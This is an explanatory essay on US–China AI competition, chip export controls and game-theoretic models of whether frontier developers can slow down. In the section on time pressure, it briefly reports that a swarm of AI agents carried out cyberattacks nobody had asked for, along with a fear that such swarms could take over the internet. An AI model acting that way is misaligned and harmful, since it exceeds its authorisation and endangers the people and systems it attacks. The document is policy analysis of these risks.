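# Export controls, US–China competition and whether AI developers can slow themselves down

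## The US–China contest over AI and why chips matter

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence are American, and most of those close behind them are Chinese. Both governments treat AI capability as a matter of national power. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or services to listed countries or users. Some of the people who build AI systems now think the technology is improving faster than anyone can make it safe, and in the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading American companies said publicly that they favoured slowing down. People disagree about whether those companies can slow down without giving China too much of an advantage, and much of the disagreement is about chips.

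### What compute is and what it buys

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips working together in large numbers inside data centres.

A developer makes a model by training it, which means running a very large body of text, code and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A program changes those numbers bit by bit until the network predicts the data better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the core of this process as training a predictor. He regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing that predictor.

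Running a finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the total can add up when a model has many customers or powers AI agents, which run it repeatedly as they work through long tasks on their own. Training and inference use the same supply of chips, so a developer short of chips may have to choose between serving its customers and building its next model.

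AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers have trained them with more compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting unseen text falls as a power law in compute, data and the number of parameters, as shown in plots that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion, provided that the data and the model grow too. A company can therefore forecast roughly what a bigger training run will achieve before it pays for one. But its costs rise steeply, because each further cut of the same proportion needs ten times the compute. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the technology analyst Kyle Chan cited estimates that American companies would together spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027.

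The link between chips and AI capability is looser than it sounds, though. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attributed most past gains in AI to more compute. The recent record is more mixed. OpenAI's own figures show little difference in basic predictive skill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Those methods also use compute, but a rival with fewer chips can copy the ideas behind them. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. Anthropic argues that such discoveries require experiments, which require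 chips, so the company with more compute also tends to find more of these improvements. That seems right, but it does not necessarily mean that a country with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the capability.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Chips are well suited to government control because few companies can make the best ones. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design AI processors, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced designs. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to them and supplies data quickly enough to keep them from sitting idle. South Korean companies such as Samsung make this memory, as does Micron in the United States. Japanese companies supply specialised chemicals and some of the manufacturing equipment. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, currently makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet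 light to print the finest circuits on silicon.

A researcher can carry an algorithm across a border in their head, but a lithography machine has to be shipped, and it needs its maker's parts and engineers for years after the sale. Washington can therefore restrict China's supply at several points, as long as its allies cooperate.

Anthropic says China has world-class researchers, plenty of data and abundant cheap energy, but that a lack of compute holds its developers back. Anthropic competes with those developers and lobbies for tighter export controls, so its account needs corroboration. Chan, who works at a think tank, agrees that the controls limit how large a model Chinese companies can train. Chan adds that they have pushed China into trying to rebuild almost the whole semiconductor industry at home, which Chan believes no single country has ever done.

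### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. By most estimates, their best models are some months behind the American ones.

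The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed, so customers can send requests and get answers but cannot download the weights, the model's trained parameters. Chinese developers have more often released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official who spoke alongside Chan, compared using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. He said that some American companies privately admit to running Chinese open models, despite their discomfort, because these cost about 5% as much. The important difference for safety is that a developer cannot take back an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards, and if the developer later decides to slow down or add protections, the copies already in circulation stay the same. Anthropic observes that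 Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

Capabilities also spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities without its developer having to repeat all the work. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this to American models on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic is right, American progress also helps Chinese developers advance. A US slowdown would then leave them less to copy, which makes it harder to estimate how much of its lead the US would lose.

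### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The plan calls for faster innovation, more infrastructure and a matching diplomatic effort.

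The following month, China's State Council (2025) issued the country's best-known statement, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, usually known as AI+. The council called for AI to spread through science, industry, consumption, public services and government, with smart devices and AI agents reaching more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also promised support for domestic AI chips and very large computing clusters.

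The two countries have different goals. Chan describes American companies as fixated on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do any mental work a person can, and Chinese policy as far more interested in putting AI to use. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post noted that the AI+ directive stops short of pursuing general intelligence, but took its emphasis on basic capabilities as a sign of larger ambitions. Edelman went further and called the "race" in American politics mostly an after-the-fact justification for policies with other motives. Even if one side has partly imagined the race, believing in it can change how that side behaves.

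### Three kinds of slowdown

Self-restraint is a developer's own decision to delay, limit or slow its work for safety when no law requires it. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development, whoever brings it about, and need not be a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay arguing for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably.

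A single developer can slow down without anyone's permission, but it alone bears the losses while its competitors at home and abroad carry on.

A country can slow all of its AI developers at once, by law or by an agreement among them. No developer then loses customers to a domestic competitor, which may worry an American company more than foreign competition does. Such a slowdown is politically and legally difficult, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. Foreign developers also remain free to catch up.

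Rival countries can also slow down together, and in principle neither loses ground. But each has to be able to check that the other is keeping its word, and Amodei treats verification as a serious obstacle to any agreement with an authoritarian government.

Amodei's plan similarly has three steps, starting with one company, then extending to the democracies and then to the world. The step Anthropic took alone, however, was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. That makes a promise to slow down easier to check, but does not itself slow anything. Objections to one kind of slowdown also may not apply to another. For example, the objection that China would overtake a company that stopped on its own does not apply to a treaty that binds China too.

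### Why months matter

Many people think a lead of a few months, which would matter little in most industries, could be decisive in AI. The main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each better model would speed up the work on the next, so the developer that starts this process first may keep extending its lead. Chips would matter even more then, because developers would need them to run the AI systems doing the research as well as the ones they sell.

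Amodei wrote in September that the loop was starting to turn across the industry, and that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. Some data also suggest that progress sped up. In November OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each successive piece of text, on average, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A competitor six months behind OpenAI would have trailed by about 0.01 at the old rate and would trail by nearly 0.08 at the new one.

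It is much less certain whether self-improvement explains the jump. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a more mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. The figures show that the pace can change abruptly, at least on this measure, but do not establish that AI caused the change.

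Governments have a more immediate reason to care about a lead of even a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the head start to break into American infrastructure. Chan shares this worry, despite being otherwise wary of talk of an AI race.

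Developers also face time pressure over safety. Amodei's essay followed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

### Two opposed claims

The first claim is that rivalry with China rules out slowing down. The argument is that if American developers ease off, Chinese developers will not, and an authoritarian state will end up with the most powerful systems. Leavy (2026) states this conclusion in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei used to hold a similar view. According to *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026), he still considered a slowdown basically impossible in January 2026 because the autocracies would carry on regardless.

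People who make this claim tend to conflate two versions of it. The first is that developers can't slow down because competition will force them all to keep going. A single real slowdown would be strong evidence against this. The second is that they can slow down but it would be reckless, which depends on how the harm from losing time compares with the danger of going too fast.

The opposing claim is that a lead protected by chip controls makes it possible to slow down. A country that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a month ahead, can use some of that time for safety and still be in front. Anthropic argued in May that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that tighter controls, together with a crackdown on distillation, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In November, in *We Must Pace the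 Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a full pause infeasible because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wanted the United States to slow down, talk to China about safety and maintain export controls. These positions are also convenient for Anthropic, which, as Karpf pointed out, was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

Even by Anthropic's figures, the American lead leaves little room to slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time well. That is about as long as the whole lead Anthropic hopes for, and far longer than the lead of "at least several months" that it estimated in May. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown could provide this time without giving up the lead, but that would depend on other companies,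 and eventually on China, as well as on chips. It is also unclear whether a country with a longer lead would use it to slow down. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing.

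## How a rival changes a developer's choice between speed and safety

Researchers have built simple mathematical models of how much safety a developer will give up when a rival is close behind. The models come from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The modeller gives each player a payoff for every outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The models show what would have to be true for rivalry to force a race, or for a lead to let a developer choose safety over speed, but they can't forecast what the United States or China will do.

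### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

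A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. If it does, its AI works with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays when

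s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

Under the paper's formula, the leader can sustain a safety level of at most Δ/e, capped at 1. If it is any more careful, the follower will find it worthwhile to cut corners on safety and overtake it.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff from staying behind | Follower's best payoff from overtaking |
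|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | just under 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | just under 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, as long as enmity stays the same. If whatever doubled the lead also doubles enmity, that level of safety does not change.

Chip controls may increase both the leader's lead (Δ) and the follower's enmity (e). They can hold back a rival's capability, but they can also convince the rival's government that the leader means to keep it down, which makes the leader's victory look worse. Only the follower's enmity enters the derivation, so for an American leader, what matters is how much Beijing would mind an American win. A control helps only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Nobody has measured e,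 though, and Δ is the amount of safety the follower would have to give up to draw level, not a number of months.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so the gap tends to shrink as teams are added. With µ and e (the enmity between teams) both at 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A higher µ lowers the risk, because capability then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

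More information can also raise the risk. With the same numbers and two teams, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each also knows the other's. A team that doesn't know where it stands must weigh a certain increase in danger against a small chance that cutting safety will decide the race. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut could be decisive, but a team may also learn that it is comfortably ahead and has less reason to cut safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found both effects in a related model, where public knowledge was safer than private knowledge except in races where a small edge in performance almost decides who wins.

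### When a bigger lead makes the race more dangerous

In Armstrong's model, a follower that cannot profitably overtake the leader loses, but real laggards can gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and use it without risk, unless its rival wins or causes a disaster first.

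A gap between the two states is safer than a tie in some conditions and more dangerous in others. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's cruder technology is unlikely to work, the laggard waits. The danger then rises if it catches up, because both states deploy. If enmity is high and the cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys it immediately, without understanding it well. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The gap is riskier than the tie when enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the laggard's technology is above a threshold. Below the threshold the tie is riskier, except at very low values, where neither state takes any risk. Stafford and colleagues proved this for cases where cautious deployment is nearly safe and reckless deployment is moderately risky, and their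 calculations suggest that it holds more widely.

This suggests that a longer lead is not always safer. A chip control that leaves China far behind might discourage it from taking risks with safety, but one that leaves it only a little behind, still capable and newly resentful, could produce the most dangerous case in the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that third countries might do better to reduce enmity than to adjust the gap, since more enmity never lowers the risk in its model and often raises it.

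There is some behavioural evidence that the side that is behind takes more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. But they were playing a game, and a government risking a real catastrophe may behave differently.

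Safety research can backfire in the same model. With enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can be willing to wait, and above 20% the leader can be too. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because states would start using a technology they had left alone. Larger improvements in safety eventually outweigh this effect.

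*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than the others often makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. An export control resembles such a subsidy in reverse because it makes compute more expensive for one side. If the comparison holds, export controls may not improve safety when American developers are only slightly more careful than Chinese ones.

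### Holding back a finished model

A developer can also continue its research at the same pace but withhold the models it builds. This choice matters most for open-weight models, because their release cannot be undone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that what withholding achieves depends largely on whom it delays. A foreign intelligence agency or a well-funded competitor may be able to steal a similar model, distil one or train its own, while a small hospital that needs AI to defend its network probably cannot.

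In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the withheld model, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. Withholding therefore gives adversaries a temporary advantage, but release could still be worse because it also gives the model to casual criminals who would never have found a substitute. Commey shows that releasing the model may be better than controlling access if adversaries find substitutes faster than some threshold, but no such threshold exists if casual misuse is severe enough.

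A developer can compromise by giving selected defenders the model first and releasing it to everyone later. Anthropic did the first half of this in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. The head start helps only if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. With Commey's baseline rates, a one-year window gives a representative defender about a 70% chance of doing this in time. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance is 11%, and even an unlimited window would not raise it much.

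Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the range and in 7.7% when Commey narrowed it.

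If the Chinese government already has an equivalent model, an American developer that withholds its own does not reduce Beijing's capability and may leave American defenders worse off. Chip controls could make withholding more worthwhile by slowing the training of substitutes. In Commey's comparison, controlled access was the best option about twice as often in the quarter of cases where adversaries obtained substitutes most slowly as in the quarter where they obtained them fastest. But Commey points out that the controls cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

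### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who say that the United States can't slow down because China won't are usually describing a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by going it alone otherwise. The name comes from Rousseau's parable, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a small animal alone.

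*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows that the same race can be either game. In its model, two countries each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

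Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A country that accelerates while its rival stays careful raises its own chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 2 to it. If the shared cost is only 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma (the American payoff comes first in each cell):

| c = 1 | China careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

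Accelerating is better for the United States in both columns, by 7 to 6 and by 5 to 3, and the same is true for China. They end up with 5 each when they could have had 6. If the shared cost is 3, they are in a stag hunt:

| c = 3 | China careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now neither country wants to accelerate if the other is careful, because 6 is better than 5. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a stag hunt when it is less. So the game depends on what the two governments believe about how much better it is to be first than second, how much corner-cutting improves the odds of being first, and how much danger it adds. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General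 Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) similarly found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The RAND model depends heavily on the assumption that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates. Once a rival is racing, a country's own restraint therefore prevents no harm. If a second racer adds to the danger, restraint has some value even when the other side shows none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game in their model.

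*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares racing alone with both sides stopping. It assumes that nothing happens if both stop, and that a side racing alone is certain to build superintelligence, which either works or ends in doom. Racing alone is then a bad bet when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses if both stop. The essay is therefore more useful for judging a complete ban than a slowdown, in which someone still builds superintelligence first. A reader objected that the people in charge may value winning far more than the essay supposes, for instance if they expect superintelligence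 to save them from ageing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a formal version of the opposing view too. It models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone must lose security, and safety work falls to the bare minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so it rules out any case in which slowing down makes a country more secure. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that governments ignore, or heavily discount, the danger to themselves.

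Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, then racing to build it also risks a great-power war and a loss of control. They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also conclude that the competition is a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They point out that one person's use of an AI model doesn't use it up, so one country's gain need not be another's loss, and that both countries would benefit from trade and from avoiding mistakes such as an accidental military escalation. This argument is convincing for medicine or office software but less so for military power, where what matters is having more than the other side. The fact that AI isn't used up by use is therefore not enough to determine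 which game two governments are playing.

A lead can also make a country readier to slow down by itself while making a joint slowdown harder to get. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can start ahead and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing disaster. The thresholds here follow from its formulas when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. Evenly matched states will each pause, if the other does, once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state instead has an 88% chance of winning when both are equally cautious, it will pause even against a racing rival once a disaster is about 1.4 times as bad. But the laggard won't pause too until a disaster is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses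 and the laggard races, which the paper calls Subversion.

Repeated interaction can help, because countries that choose their pace again every year can punish a rival for accelerating, provided they notice. Abraham and colleagues find that this works best while the end of the race still looks distant and careful progress brings good returns in the meantime. As the end gets closer, future punishment matters less.

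*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the more capable firm's abilities get ahead of that knowledge. Racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is low enough, but it is no longer stable once the danger is high enough. At levels in between, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Pacing holds because each firm knows that if it pulls ahead, its rival will race to catch up.

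Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond. Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous need not conflict with this, because it comes from a model in which teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. A model with repeated choices probably fits frontier developers better, since they release new models every few months.

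### What the models leave out

America and China each have several frontier developers, so the two players in most of these models can't simply be read as the two countries. In Armstrong's formula, Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best. If both are American, holding back a Chinese company in third place does not change Δ. In that case, a national lead of many months does not help a company whose nearest domestic competitor is weeks behind.

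Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but weighs only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. One developer's restraint achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

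These figures are illustrative, as Gan says. The 75% and the 18 months come from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition that would make developers race that fast. The model can show how competition would produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that the real competition is that strong.

Most of the models also omit copying. Armstrong's teams have fixed capabilities, whereas a real follower can distil the leader's AI models or read its papers. A leader may therefore lose less ground by slowing down, and gain less by speeding up, than the simple models predict. Abraham and colleagues note that if coming second and learning from the first is an advantage, the incentive to race could weaken or even reverse. In Gan's model, developers that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Gan adds that real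 developers publish late and selectively, and that foreign rivals read what they publish.

The models also treat each government as a single player with one settled aim. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues combine the rewards of inventing AI with those of using it, but a country that cares mainly about using it may lose little by coming second. One country could then face a prisoner's dilemma while the other faces a stag hunt. Governments also give up some of their lead in exchange for other things. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee on the sales, and none of these models includes a player who would make that trade.

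## What the US chip controls forbid and how they have changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, writes the chip controls. Exporters can apply for a licence to sell controlled chips, so the controls are not an outright ban. Officials refuse almost all applications under a presumption of denial, but weigh each sale individually under case-by-case review. Some of the largest policy changes since 2022 altered how officials review applications without changing the list of controlled chips.

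The rules also apply outside the United States, including to the Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The "foreign direct product rule" lets the US government claim authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment, as almost every advanced chip factory does. On paper, then, a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by buying from a Taiwanese manufacturer or a Malaysian reseller.

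### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the speed they advertise is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Many AI chips do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives them the same score at both lengths.

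Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its H20 at 148 trillion:

H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

Under the 2023 rule, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. The H100 has more than three times that. Weaker chips face a second test, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This test stops buyers from building a powerful system out of many small chips that each score below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower band covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A company could send these to China if it notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days.

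The H20 has a density of about 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, so it fell outside the lower band. Nvidia had clearly designed it around the thresholds, as it had done earlier with the H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the original rule, set a similar limit of 4,800 but applied it only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The H800 had the processing power of an H100 but slower links, so it did not need a licence until BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023.

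| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference. A chip generating an answer spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and the H20 can do this at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing power, so it is a poor chip for training a large model. But it is considerably better at serving one than its TPP indicates.

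### Chipmaking machines and memory

The October 2022 rule covered chipmaking tools as well as finished chips, because China could otherwise make its own chips. It required licences for certain chipmaking machines, and for other American goods bound for Chinese factories that make advanced processors or advanced memory. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping those factories, even with equipment that contains nothing American. Washington reviewed applications case by case if the factory in China belonged to a company from the United States or a friendly country. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix now depend on annual licences to bring tools into their plants in China, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

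American controls on chipmaking machines would achieve much less if Dutch and Japanese companies could fill the orders. The Netherlands has never let ASML send China an extreme ultraviolet machine. After talks with Washington, the Dutch government also began requiring licences in September 2023 for the more advanced of ASML's immersion machines. These use an older technology, but they can still produce quite advanced chips if the factory prints each layer in several passes. A year later the government extended the requirement to two older immersion models. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Neither government named China as the target, and under both countries' rules China could still buy many less advanced machines and keep those it already had.

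In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, to high-bandwidth memory. It also added 140 organisations to its list of restricted companies. The memory control covers stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of area, which included every stack in production at the time. BIS wanted to slow China's effort to build its own advanced chips for AI and weapons. Such chips need fast memory as well as good processors. The control does not separately cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could go on selling the H20 with its memory attached.

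### Tightening, from 2022 to January 2025

BIS justified the first rule on military and human-rights grounds, arguing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its own citizens. The argument that controls allow more time for AI safety came from others. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular military users. BIS argued that these no longer worked well, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian industry to defence, made it hard to tell who would end up using a chip. The new rule therefore covered the whole country. BIS introduced it without consulting on a draft, and later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on machines and parts.

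The October 2023 rule, which took effect that November, dealt with workarounds. BIS changed the chip tests and extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China. It also required a licence to send the chips to any company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. BIS explained that Chinese firms could otherwise set up servers in other countries and continue training their AI models there.

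The rule covered chips going to Chinese-owned companies but left a large gap, because a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system and introduced the first controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries and companies that accepted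 security conditions access to the best models and the chips to train them. Most of the requirements would have applied from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement followed protests from the industry and from American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

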